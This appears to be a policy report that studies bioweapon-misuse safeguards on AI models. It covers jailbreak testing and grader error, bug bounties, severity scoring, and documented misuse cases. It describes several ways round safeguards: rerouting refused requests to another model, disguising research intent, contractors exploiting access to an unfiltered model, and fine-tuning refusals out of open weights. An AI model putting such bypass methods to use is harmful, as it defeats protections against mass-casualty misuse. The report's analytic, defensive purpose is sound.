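### Errors in automated marking

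A test with hundreds of thousands of prompts produces too many answers for people to read. Timm and colleagues used three AI graders, which scored whether an answer complied, whether it was relevant, and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. An answer counted as a success only if it passed all three. The expected content came from another company's jailbroken model, so the graders were partly checking whether one model's answer resembled another's.

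To check the graders, five members of FAR.AI's red team marked 600 answers by hand. The graders had wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes, too few to lift a jailbreak over the 75% bar. They had also missed 23.6% of the successful attacks, which is more serious. If those misses were random, a jailbreak that worked on every request would score only about 76%, just enough to count as universal. One that worked on 95% of requests would score about 73% and usually fall short.

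The problem is worse in biology, where the graders missed a third of the successes. If the misses were random, a perfect jailbreak would score about 67% on average and usually fail to qualify as universal. They probably aren't random, because a complete answer should be easier to recognise than a borderline one, and ten jailbreaks qualified in biology on Grok 4.3. The estimate of missed successes also rests on only 60 successful answers. Even so, the absence of universal jailbreaks in biology is weaker evidence than it looks.

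The check gives almost no information about how often the graders miss successful attacks on the strongest models. After a second review, the human markers found no successful attacks among 200 answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so there were none for the graders to miss. Timm and colleagues argue that the graders' errors don't affect the comparison between models, and the errors seem unlikely to explain a gap of 385 to zero. They matter more for the claim that a particular model has no universal jailbreak.

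Human marking also has limits. FAR.AI's markers were experts in red-teaming but not in weapons. They judged whether an answer was specific, relevant and usable, but could not tell whether it was correct.

### Paying outsiders to break in

A developer's own staff may share the blind spots of the people who built the safeguards. UK AISI's guide recommends having third parties, such as bug bounty platforms, gather evidence or review evidence the developer has gathered. In a bug bounty, the developer pays outsiders who find and report weaknesses.

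For one week in February 2025, Anthropic let outsiders attack a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by its first classifiers. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 people took part, logging more than 300,000 exchanges. Four teams earned a total of $55,000 for universal jailbreaks, near-universal ones or several narrower ones. The prizes came to about 18 cents per exchange, and most participants were unpaid, so Anthropic got a lot of testing for little money.

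The result of a bounty depends on who enters and what they stand to gain. If nobody claims the prize, the safeguards may be strong, or the prize may be too small to attract the best attackers. Some people may also prefer to keep a good jailbreak for themselves. The rules also affect the result, because a participant who has to get the model to answer a fixed set of questions may find an attack that works on those questions and few others.

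People outside such programmes take a risk by testing. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* notes that trying to get harmful answers breaks the developers' usage policies, and that legal protection for security researchers may not clearly cover jailbreaks. Gleave, who co-wrote it, leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release. He and his co-authors say that despite those contacts, companies still dispute how serious a finding is and decide alone when to fix it. Testers with fewer contacts may therefore not report what they find, and a developer could wrongly take the lack of reports as a sign that its model is secure.

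### Automated red teams

Bounties and expert teams are slow, and a developer may change its classifiers several times before a test ends. On 19 October 2026, in an update to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic announced an automated system that it says can do the same job faster and better. Anthropic compared the system with the bounties it had run on its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September. Across eight questions and three generations of classifiers, the system beat the best human entry in 23 of 24 comparisons and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

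If the result holds up, developers could attack every new classifier before release and again whenever they change it, which would make UK AISI's advice on regular reassessment much easier to follow. A bounty that turns up few or no jailbreaks would also be less reassuring, since the best human entries were evidently weaker than the strongest possible attacks on these classifiers.

Anthropic built the classifiers, the attacking system and the comparison, and it hasn't yet published the fuller account it promised. In the update, it doesn't explain how it scored the entries, how much computing the system used, or whether the system could see information about the classifiers that outsiders could not. Inside information would help the system find weaknesses, but it would also make the results a poorer guide to what an outside attacker could do. The times aren't directly comparable, because a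 bounty can stay open for weeks while its participants work on it for only a few hours. The 24 comparisons reuse the same eight questions, so they don't show how well the system would do on the much wider range that a weapons project would involve.

The update also does not report whether the people or the automated system found a universal jailbreak. Beating the best human entry could mean getting full answers to all eight questions, or only slightly more detail on one of them. The first would be a much more serious failure of the classifiers than the second.

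## How much help does a jailbreak give, and what follows its discovery?

A successful jailbreak gets a model to answer a request it was meant to refuse, but the answer may be wrong, and the model may refuse the next question. Headlines tend to imply that the answer is correct and that a correct answer is enough to produce a usable weapon. Someone trying to make a weapon would need correct answers, and probably many of them.

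Whether a model complied is the easiest part to check, but graders can still get it wrong. Franco (2026) ran automated attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, using 7,826 harmful requests of many kinds. An attack counted as a jailbreak only if at least two of three AI judges confirmed it, because tests with a single judge over-report success. The graders behind FAR.AI's leaderboard mostly under-reported it. A panel gives a more reliable count of compliant answers, but its agreement that an answer looks like a complete protocol doesn't show that the protocol would work. A specialist can judge that better, but nobody can responsibly build a weapon to test the instructions.

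### The demonstrations of 2026

In April 2026 The New York Times published Dance's *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*, which reported on conversations between chatbots and scientists who test them. According to the article, Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, shared chats in which ChatGPT explained a way to spread a biological agent over a city, Gemini ranked pathogens by the damage they could do to livestock industries, and Claude produced a recipe for a new toxin. He considered other chats too dangerous to share. A summary by the news site SFist also quotes David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, who said a chatbot "was answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it" when it volunteered further steps in a hypothetical attack.

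The scientists judged these answers themselves. They are well qualified to say whether the biology made sense, and SFist reports that other researchers confirmed some of Esvelt's findings. But, as with expert red-teaming, a transcript that alarms an expert may be less useful to a novice. SFist mentions jailbreaks in only some of the cases. In others, the chatbot may have failed to refuse even without one, which is a different fault and probably easier to fix.

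In July, The Wall Street Journal made public a Cisco test that got potentially dangerous answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) gives an 88% success rate for attacks in its headline, but that figure appears to come from a separate, general test by Cisco in May. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), 88.3% of extended attacks on xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast succeeded in the May test. Grok is not one of the three chatbots in the test reported in July.

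The article's subheading adds that biology experts found some responses "dangerously accurate", but the sentence before it is about ordinary users who had asked ChatGPT about poisons. A hurried reader could conclude that experts checked Cisco's answers about biological weapons and found 88% of them accurate. Five turns are also far fewer than the dozens of queries in Anthropic's threat model.

### "It was already public"

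Google, OpenAI and Anthropic said the answers in the New York Times transcripts reflected publicly available information and did not enable real-world harm, according to SFist. That may well be true of any single fact, and anyone with a search engine can check it, but a plan also requires choosing which facts to use.

Esvelt was concerned that some chatbots combined scientific knowledge with strategic planning, and Relman's chatbot raised points he had not asked about. In both cases, the chatbots helped by selecting what mattered from a literature that is mostly irrelevant or wrong. Troubleshooting is another kind of help that a published paper can't give. Brent and McKelvey argue that models can put into words what makes a technical project succeed, and they report that three models released in 2024 gave accurate instructions. Anthropic argued in 2025 that a website cannot help a reader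 who gets stuck halfway through a procedure, which is hard to reconcile with its defence of Claude's answers.

The transcripts can't settle the dispute, because nobody gave the same tasks to people who had only a search engine. The uplift trials did include that comparison, but they used models with the safeguards removed, not jailbroken ones. People with a model wrote much better plans than people with only the internet, so the evidence on written planning favours the scientists. In the laboratory, novices with a model did no better at the core sequence of tasks than novices with only the internet, which gives some support to the companies' claim about real-world harm.

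### Why the length of the project matters

Anthropic worries most about jailbreaks that are universal and also preserve the model's abilities, so that its answers stay as specific and correct as usual. Its February 2026 risk report calls these "highly effective universal jailbreaks" and treats both properties as matters of degree. A non-expert who needs months of help would not get it from a jailbreak that stopped working after a week or made the answers unreliable.

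A simple model shows why small losses of quality could matter so much. Suppose a project needs *n* correct answers, each answer is correct with probability *q*, and the user can't spot the wrong ones. Then

chance that every answer is correct = qⁿ

| Correct answers needed | If 95% of answers are correct | If 85% of answers are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 85% |
| 5 | 77% | 44% |
| 24 | 29% | 2% |

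In this invented example, a jailbreak that lowers accuracy from 95% to 85% barely affects someone with one question, but it almost rules out success for someone who needs two dozen correct answers. The example understates a real user's chances, since they would notice some failures and ask again. But asking again requires a jailbreak that still works, which is Anthropic's point about persistence.

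The argument is weakest if an attacker needs only a few answers. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of the company's August report, the blogger thezvi (2026) objects that someone might face only one or a few bottlenecks, which a single conversation could remove. Anthropic had cited the models' poor strategic judgement as a reason to expect little help from one conversation. thezvi replies that the attacker may already have a strategy and lack only a tactical detail or a specific piece of knowledge.

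In Anthropic's planning trial, participants had two days with a Claude Opus 4 without safeguards, more than most people would get from one jailbroken session, and every plan they produced still had critical failures. This supports Anthropic's position, at least for novices using a model from May 2025. The later review of the eight-week laboratory trial gives the objection some support, because many participants had used the wrong DNA, and one correct answer could have got them past that step. However, most participants with a workable design still failed.

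The persistence argument therefore seems fairly strong for novices, who have many gaps to fill, and weaker for a trained biologist who is missing one piece. It should also weaken as models improve, because a plan with fewer errors needs less follow-up. Anthropic says that if short sessions do give meaningful help, its filters would still reduce the risk, because they are meant to block brief requests too and many jailbreaks make answers worse. However, it has less confidence in its safeguards in that case.

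A long project should also give a developer more chances to notice the user. But by February 2026 Anthropic had "de-emphasized" the searches of past conversations it described in 2025, because it had not found the results actionable enough to make the searches a priority. Someone who got past the live filters might therefore face less scrutiny afterwards than the 2025 design implied, which makes the length of a project less reassuring.

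### Do jailbreaks make the answers worse?

Anthropic says that most of the jailbreaks it has learned of appear to degrade the model's abilities, "sometimes substantially". It bases this on what it calls limited testing and gives no figures, and it redacted part of the supporting note for public safety. The UK AI Security Institute, by contrast, found that its own jailbreaks reduced the models' accuracy only slightly.

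The two accounts may describe different jailbreaks. The institute's experts can keep improving an attack until the answers are good, whereas someone competing for a bounty may stop once the attack earns a payment. A poor jailbreak can also be improved. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how government testers built an automated system that turned a less effective jailbreak into an effective universal one. (CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the institute's American counterpart.) The typical loss of answer quality across known jailbreaks is therefore a poor guide to risk, because a capable attacker would look for the jailbreak that reduces quality least.

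Comparing a jailbroken model with a helpful-only version would measure how much the jailbreak degrades its answers, especially if specialists marked the answers without knowing which model had written them. In Anthropic's bounty programme, an automated system assesses only how informative the answers to eight biological questions are, and an informative answer can be wrong. Without published figures, outsiders can't tell whether degraded answers are a real second line of defence or just a result of weaker attacks.

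### From a private report to a severity grade

Developers usually learn of a bypass privately. Anthropic pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak of its biology filters, and smaller sums for narrower ones to keep people taking part. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement and attack a free version of the model, where Anthropic can watch their attempts and use them to train its filters. An average of more than 100 people a month have been active since May 2025.

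The bounty scheme depends on paying more for a jailbreak than it would sell for elsewhere. Anthropic pays outside firms to search black markets for jailbreaks on sale, partly to learn whether its bounties are too low. It thinks an attacker is unlikely to buy a jailbreak there, because the seller would have to avoid every buyer who might claim the bounty, and the attacker would run an extra risk of getting caught.

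thezvi concludes from the August report that the UK government's AI Security Institute is much better than Anthropic's other channels at finding new jailbreaks. If so, a month in which the bounty programme finds few jailbreaks is weak evidence that the filters are sound.

The developer then has to decide how serious the finding is. In its February report, Anthropic says its response to a biology jailbreak depends on whether the jailbreak is widely known, how universal it is, how well it preserves the model's abilities, what a fix would take, and how the fix would affect legitimate users. The report gives no scale for combining these factors. Anthropic has published a scale only for cyberattacks, in an early draft released with its account of Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity filters.

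In that draft, Anthropic scores a jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores to reach a level from 0 to 4, with each level meant to be several times more serious than the last:

- capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have
- breadth, or how many different tasks it works on
- ease of weaponization, or how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack
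- discoverability, or how easily an attacker could obtain it

Reviewers can raise the resulting level, for example if no fix is likely soon, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated 0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw disclosed in December 2021. The example assumes that no other tool could find the flaw at that time, so a jailbreak that got a model to find it would have been severe. Today the same behaviour would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw.

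Parts of the scale would carry over to biology. A jailbreak scores lower if its output is so unreliable that an expert has to pick out the good answers, which matches the concern about degraded quality. The scale also includes the point that a broad technique is more likely to cover every step when harm depends on completing several. But the top score for capability gain goes to jailbreaks that give expert-level output or speed up experts, and help that is useful only to novices counts for less, even though novices are the main concern in biology. The test of what is already available would also need to change, because anyone who runs a scanner can use it to find a software flaw, while a novice who reads a published paper still has to work out what to do. And a security team can test attack code on an isolated computer, but there is no safe equivalent for a pathogen.

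Even in cybersecurity, people who have seen the same evidence can disagree about how serious a jailbreak is. Willison (2026) quotes an Atlantic article about a White House report on a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company, read the report unpaid at Anthropic's request. She said the model had refused one request about some insecure code and accepted another, and that this was "the model working as intended" for defensive work. With an agreed scale, the two sides would still have disagreed, but each would have had to say what the jailbreak gave an attacker that other tools did not.

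### Repair, and how long it takes

Developers can respond to a jailbreak by retraining their filters, but this may block more legitimate biology requests. Before Anthropic deploys a significant change, it generally runs a dedicated bounty to check that the new version is robust. It also sends identical test prompts to its own service and to the Amazon and Google platforms that offer its models, because a fix on one platform is of limited use if the weakness remains on another.

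By February 2026 Anthropic had fixed every jailbreak it had learned of through its bounty and outside testers except the most recent, which it was still working on. It admitted that the fixes had taken longer than it had hoped but did not publish how long they took.

The company had earlier forecast that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. It counts a jailbreak as publicly known if someone could readily find it with an internet search. The forecast is more reassuring if an attacker needs access throughout a project. Over 90 days, one day in ten would give an attacker nine days of access, and one in five would give 18. Someone could ask dozens of questions in nine days, but couldn't ask about a problem that hadn't arisen yet, so interruptions would probably slow the project more than stop it. The forecast is not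 very reassuring if an attacker needs only one session. If each day had an independent one-in-ten chance, the probability of at least one opportunity in 30 days would be 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. In practice the days would cluster, so the wait could be longer.

So far the record is better than the forecast. In February, Anthropic knew of no time in at least the previous six months when such a jailbreak had been public. Its searches of private forums had also found none, though it acknowledged that it might not have gained access to the right ones.

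The slow repairs don't contradict this record, because those jailbreaks were still private. But a private jailbreak is harmless only until someone else finds it or the finder shares it. Anthropic observes that many of the jailbreaks exploit overlapping weaknesses, so one repair may also block jailbreaks Anthropic hasn't discovered. Until the repair is ready, the overlap also makes it more likely that a second person will find a working jailbreak.

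### What to publish

In software security, researchers often publish the details of a flaw once a fix is available, so that users know to install it. Users of a hosted model have nothing to install, and publishing a jailbreak may put other companies' models at risk if those models lack comparable filters. Publishing also makes a jailbreak more severe on Anthropic's draft cyber scale, which gives the full score for discoverability to a public jailbreak and can give zero to one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential.

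Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the developer has fixed the problem. A developer can partly address this by publishing the general kind of weakness, the time it took to repair and the result of the retest, while withholding the prompts. Anthropic has done part of this in describing the weaknesses that CAISI and the UK institute found. The retest matters because the first fix may not be enough. The company whose chatbot had alarmed Relman added safeguards after his tests, but he thought they were insufficient.

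## What misuse and safeguard failures have been found in real use?

Actual misuse is harder to study than the potential misuse tested in trials and red-teaming, because conversations with a chatbot are private and usually only the developer can review them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) is one of the few public records. It describes five cases in which scientists used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. As far as Anthropic knows, no private company had previously published such evidence from its own platform.

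All five cases involved working scientists who accessed Claude from regions where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts it found but withheld the names of the researchers, their institutions and their countries. It does not claim that any of the researchers intended harm.

### Five biological cases

The first case came to light because a classifier blocked a request in May 2026 for help with a grant application. The application was for *gain-of-function* research on the chikungunya virus, which is spread by mosquitoes and can cause severe pain for weeks or months. Gain-of-function research alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties. The application suggested that the researchers were civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military institute. That combination led Anthropic to investigate, and it found an unauthorised platform that served dozens of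 life scientists, many of them virologists.

The classifier blocked every exchange about the application, but the platform's developer had set it up to send a competitor's model any requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts in May, but the operator regained access within days and developed this arrangement further, with Claude writing much of the new code. The developer had presented the job as a way to reduce unnecessary refusals, and a biology filter would be unlikely to block ordinary programming. The virus research also continued, and Claude helped edit its written results, which described the changes to the virus as losses of function rather than gains.

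In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how a highly lethal bird flu adapts to mammals. Such research can help health agencies recognise a dangerous strain early, but it can also help someone create one. The research plan was at a very early stage, although the researcher's group probably had samples of the virus. The researcher used only Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which are among Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic says this is because its classifiers block such work on the stronger ones. When Anthropic retired Sonnet 4, the researcher moved to Haiku 4.5 rather than to a more capable model, which fits that explanation.

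Anthropic estimates that the uplift in this case was limited and mostly clerical, though it counts help with designing studies as part of that uplift. Its earlier test results give some reason to doubt this estimate. Haiku 4.5 had come fairly close to the company's threshold for stronger protections on one long virology task, and novices had written better plans with Sonnet 4 than with the internet alone. A trained virologist would probably gain less than a novice from the same model. But Anthropic based its estimate on reading the exchanges, and it could not see how far the researcher would have got without them.

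In the third case, a customer of a reseller used a much more capable model, Claude Opus 5, to write a complete grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the plans for setbacks. The application was for a state-associated laboratory that wanted to identify how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox and mpox, evade the immune system, and to show that removing this ability made them milder. The classifiers let the work through because it was dual use and its stated aim was to weaken a virus. Anthropic points out that the results would be equally useful to someone who wanted to preserve or strengthen the viruses' ability to evade the immune system. How much the model helped depends on how good the application was, which Anthropic doesn't discuss.

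The last two cases concern toxins, which can't spread from person to person. One researcher built a catalogue of animal venom components and a system for designing new ones, with the stated goal of finding painkillers and other medicines. That goal is plausible, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug developed from snake venom. But the catalogue also covered molecules that could paralyse people. The other researcher used Claude to redesign several toxins for a national research programme, and told it to describe some of them vaguely in progress reports.

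The classifiers hardly interfered with either project. Anthropic says Claude's help across the dual-use work it has found ranged from organising documents to actually speeding up research, but it doesn't rate how much Claude helped with each project.

### Filters built for novices

The classifiers worked roughly as Anthropic intended. They are meant to keep novices from getting help with known biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. None of the people in the five cases appears to have been a novice, and the two toxin researchers were working on new compounds. The classifiers therefore had the most effect in the first two cases, where the research was about making dangerous viruses more dangerous, and very little effect in the other three.

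Even where the filters worked, users had alternatives. The bird flu researcher still got help from a weaker model, though it was less valuable. The chikungunya platform could turn to another company. Switching may work well for anyone Claude refuses, since at least one competing model refused hardly any of SecureBio's risky prompts.

A wider filter would have caught more of this work but also blocked people developing painkillers. Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't separate beneficial requests from harmful ones when a technical question doesn't reveal what the user wants. It now argues that trusted access programmes are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities. It also wants to keep records of conversations. Some of the platform's users had reached Claude through services that retained no data, leaving investigators little to examine.

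Trusted access would also have difficulty with users like these. They had already disguised their location, and a vetting programme has to be harder to deceive than a location check.

The bans are limited evidence of dangerous research, because Anthropic banned the two toxin researchers for using Claude from a region where it isn't available. A scientist in a permitted country could have asked the same questions without breaking that rule, and the biology filter would probably have allowed most of them.

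### Can anyone establish intent?

Several of the users tried to hide something, but this is weak evidence about their aims. Anyone who uses Claude from a blocked region has to conceal their location, whether they are working on a vaccine or a weapon. The instruction to keep toxin descriptions vague is more suspicious, though a researcher might also give it to protect unpublished work.

Anthropic argues that sophisticated actors make dangerous projects look like ordinary research, and that only careless ones announce what they are doing. This is probably true, so an innocent explanation isn't very reassuring. But it also makes suspicions about a project hard to test, because an honest project and a well-disguised one would look alike.

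The scientists themselves may not know what the state intends to do with their results. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work. A user's honest account of a project's purpose might therefore be wrong.

Outside reviewers were more certain than Anthropic. The New York Times report *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (Volz) quotes Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who read the findings before publication, calling them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said of the chikungunya work: "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised."

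Klein's statement is closer to what the published evidence supports. Weber believes that Russia, China and North Korea are still developing biological weapons, and according to the US intelligence assessment that Anthropic cites, several states probably have active biological and chemical programmes. If so, some state-backed research probably contributes to weapons. That makes each case more worrying, but it doesn't show which cases, if any, belong to such a programme.

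The five cases also can't show how common this work is, because Anthropic chose them as notable examples. A better indication comes from a search of 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, which found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential. Anthropic thinks the cases show that state-linked researchers routinely get around its access controls to use Claude in significant dual-use work, often knowing that the work is dual use. It says it does not regard them as evidence of "the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude".

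None of the five attackers was untrained, although the filters were built mainly to stop novices. The filters may deter novices, or very few may try. A report on the most notable cases may also have left out clumsy attempts that failed.

### A failed rocket test in Yemen

Intent is much clearer in the report's section on conventional weapons. Anthropic describes three cases in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The group in Yemen was developing a guided rocket and two kinds of longer-range missile. Anthropic doesn't name the group, but Volz writes that the context points clearly to the Houthis, a militia backed by Iran.

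The group used Claude in place of human software engineers to write the programs that steer and stabilise a rocket in flight. Its members ran several copies of the model at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the first one's code. According to Anthropic, the people in its weapons-development cases already had the relevant expertise and access to hardware. Claude therefore added labour and software skill to an existing project.

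Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the group's requests. The members hid what the software was for, and no single conversation showed the whole project. Software that stabilises a flying vehicle also has civilian uses, and so does much of biology.

The group test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, and within hours members of the group asked Claude to help them work out why. Anthropic has no evidence that the group has put a working weapon into service.

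One failed launch is not much evidence about the value of the model's help, because Anthropic saw only part of the programme and the fault may have had nothing to do with the software. The members' response to the failure is more informative. The novices in the eight-week laboratory trial could also ask a model why something had failed, but they often couldn't use the answer well or recognise a bad one. A team with experience and its own equipment can probably do both better, so the trial's weak result shouldn't reassure anyone about groups like this one.

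Banning the accounts could not undo the help, because the group had already built simulation tools that run offline and don't depend on Claude. A biology attacker who received a protocol would also keep it after a ban, but working software can keep running without further advice. Anthropic has since introduced classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development, areas its biology filters were never meant to cover.

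### Bans at OpenAI and a shooting in Canada

Much of what is known about similar requests at OpenAI comes from a Wall Street Journal investigation. According to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026), the newspaper reported on 25 July that hundreds of users around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make and use biological weapons and poisons, and had received detailed answers. The requests increased after OpenAI upgraded the chatbot in the summer of 2025. Some users got step-by-step guides that employees thought a high-school biology student could follow, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*.

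Herald Business reports that specialists in biology and terrorism reviewed the conversations and found some of the answers lethally accurate. Their judgement has the same limits as that of the scientists who tested chatbots for The New York Times, but these questions came from real users, not from researchers trying to expose a weakness.

Some of the hundreds of users who asked about weapons may have been curious, writing fiction or testing the safeguards, rather than trying to build one. The requests also differed greatly in seriousness. One subject was ricin, a poison that harms only those exposed to it. Another request was for a measles virus that the vaccine would not stop, which could cause far more harm but would take advanced laboratory work to make. The count leaves out anyone who, like the scientists in Anthropic's cases, asked questions that looked like normal research.

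The Decoder also reports that OpenAI rated GPT-5 as high-risk in the summer of 2025 and lowered the rating that autumn, although employees kept finding problematic answers after the release. Those answers don't strictly conflict with the lower rating, because the rating concerned how much the model could help a person with limited education, while a dangerous answer mainly shows that the safeguards failed to stop it.

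OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not tell US law enforcement, and no US law required it to. A spokesperson told the newspaper that the company's safety measures had become "significantly stronger".

OpenAI had already faced questions about a similar decision. In February, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that the company had banned a ChatGPT account in June 2025 for breaking its usage policy but had not referred the owner to the police. Systems that scan for misuse, including possible support for violence, had detected the account. Canadian police allege that its 18-year-old owner went on to kill eight people and injure about 25 in the town of Tumbler Ridge before taking her own life.

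This connects a chatbot user to an actual attack, but it does not establish that ChatGPT contributed to it. A shooting also takes much less technical knowledge than a biological weapon, so a model has less to add. The case is better evidence of the limits of a ban, since a banned user is still free to act. OpenAI had a warning that the police did not have, but it would have been hard to know at the time how serious it was, particularly if most of the people whose accounts the company bans never hurt anyone.

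### Eleven months without filters

A safeguard can also fail because it isn't running. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed in a Risk Report that its biological classifiers had not covered any traffic on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. The gap lasted from May 2025, when the company first released a model with these protections, until April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The great majority of these people could hold open-ended conversations.

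The cause was a setting intended for internal use. It stopped the filters from blocking content and turned off the records that would have flagged suspicious exchanges for review. Anthropic began the chikungunya investigation after a classifier blocked a request. Without those records, the same request would have raised no alarm on the contractor platforms. If the models still had their refusal training, it may not have helped much, because refusal training alone is fairly easy to defeat.

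Outside companies recruited the contractors and were responsible for vetting them. Anthropic admits that many of these companies could not have screened out even someone seeking a known chemical or biological weapon, and that such a person could probably have been hired by one of them. A random group of 50,000 people might well include nobody who wanted to build a weapon, but the group would not have been random if someone had learned about the gap and applied because of it.

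Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent during those months for misuse of the access. According to The Next Web, the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming exercises, which left 62. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 from the red-teaming group. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations were potentially dual use.

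This is good evidence that there was no widespread abuse, but it is less conclusive about a single careful attacker. Staff read 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts and found no misuse, which is compatible, at the 95% level, with misuse in up to about 35 of the 378. Those transcripts matter especially because Anthropic named red-teaming as the kind of job in which a threat actor could have got this access. The result also depends on how many harmful conversations Claude Sonnet 5 overlooked, since the September cases involving scientists had shown that a worrying conversation can look ordinary.

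Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased the risk of real harm, partly because most of the conversations were short. That reason relies on Anthropic's disputed view that an attacker needs sustained help.

In February 2026 Anthropic said it knew of no highly effective universal jailbreak that had recently been public. That may have been correct, but because of the gap, tens of thousands of contractors could have got past the classifiers without one at the time. Anthropic had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk in its February report. It now rates the risk at that time as low, up from its original rating of very low.

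In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors had found another way around the controls, exploiting a flaw to use models beyond their assigned work. For about two weeks, these models included Claude Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable, without the classifiers that block biological content. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and, after reviewing the logs, judged the risk low. thezvi agrees that the contractors probably didn't use the model for biological weapons, and thinks they much more likely wanted its answers to train another model.

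Anthropic says that finding the eleven-month gap makes it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about. thezvi thinks this is the right worry, and would suspect that anyone who claims to have beaten the classifiers has only found a place where they don't apply. Red-teaming the classifiers can't reveal such a place, so someone has to check whether every route to the model passes through them. Anthropic says it published the failure partly so that other developers would look for the same gap. No other developer has published a comparable account of its own safeguards, according to The Next Web, so it is impossible to tell whether Anthropic's mistake was unusual.

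## What changes when anyone can download the model?

Anthropic could quickly cut off the contractors who had gained access to Claude Mythos Preview because the model ran on computers the company controlled. The developer of an *open-weight* model gives up that control by publishing the model's *weights*, the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model responds. Anyone can then download the weights, run the model on their own or rented machines, and change it.

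### What is left of the safeguards

Once someone has downloaded the model, the developer has no account to check or ban. It never sees the conversations, so it could not begin an investigation like the one into the chikungunya research. The developer can publish a classifier guard with the model, but the user can leave it off. It can also publish a repaired version, but people who want to exploit the weakness will keep the old one.

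Refusal training stays with the model because it is part of the weights, but further training can remove it. OpenAI did this to its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, before releasing it in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the altered version refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. The paper adds that people have already published "uncensored" versions of many earlier open models, so a user may not need to do any training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that further training can also consistently undo existing techniques for making refusals harder to remove, within several hundred steps, each a small adjustment to the weights.

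With an open model, the share of attackers who get the model's full help (*a* in the rough formula for expected attacks) could be close to 1 whatever the developer does. The risk then depends mainly on how much the model raises an attacker's chance of success.

Resistance to jailbreaks is therefore weak evidence about the risk from a model that anyone can download. Before Reflection AI released Beam, Gray Swan's automated attacker made up to 200 attempts at each of 50 biological and 50 chemical scenarios, and succeeded in fewer than half of the scenarios. That result would be useful for assessing a hosted chatbot, but someone with Beam's weights can remove the refusals instead of looking for a jailbreak.

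Refusals may still stop casual users, and companies that host Beam for their customers can add filters. Many people will probably use one of these companies, because even the most compressed version of Beam is roughly 250 gigabytes, too large for an ordinary home computer. But a determined user can rent a larger machine and run Beam without those filters.

The developer has two defences left. It can try to keep hazardous knowledge out of the model, or test what the model could do without safeguards and withhold the weights if those capabilities are too dangerous.

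### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, trained several small language models from scratch to test whether filtering the training data works. For the strictest version, they removed every document containing two or more terms from a list related to biological threats, about 8% of the documents. For a milder version, they used a classifier to restore harmless documents in the last phase of training. The classifier added less than 1% to the computation.

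The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. The models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after the main training. The filtered models did no worse than unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects.

This is the best evidence for filtering, but the models were small. Beam has more than 70 times as many parameters. The researchers stopped training the unfiltered model once it could answer half of the biology questions in the WMDP test, where guessing scores 25%, so the filter had little knowledge to remove. A larger model might also infer some of what the filter removed.

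Thinking Machines, the company behind the open-weight model Inkling, acknowledges this possibility in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. It still thinks filtering is promising for biology, because much of the relevant knowledge consists of specific experimental findings that a model has to read somewhere. A model is less likely to reason its way to the right conditions for an experiment than to the answer to a mathematical problem.

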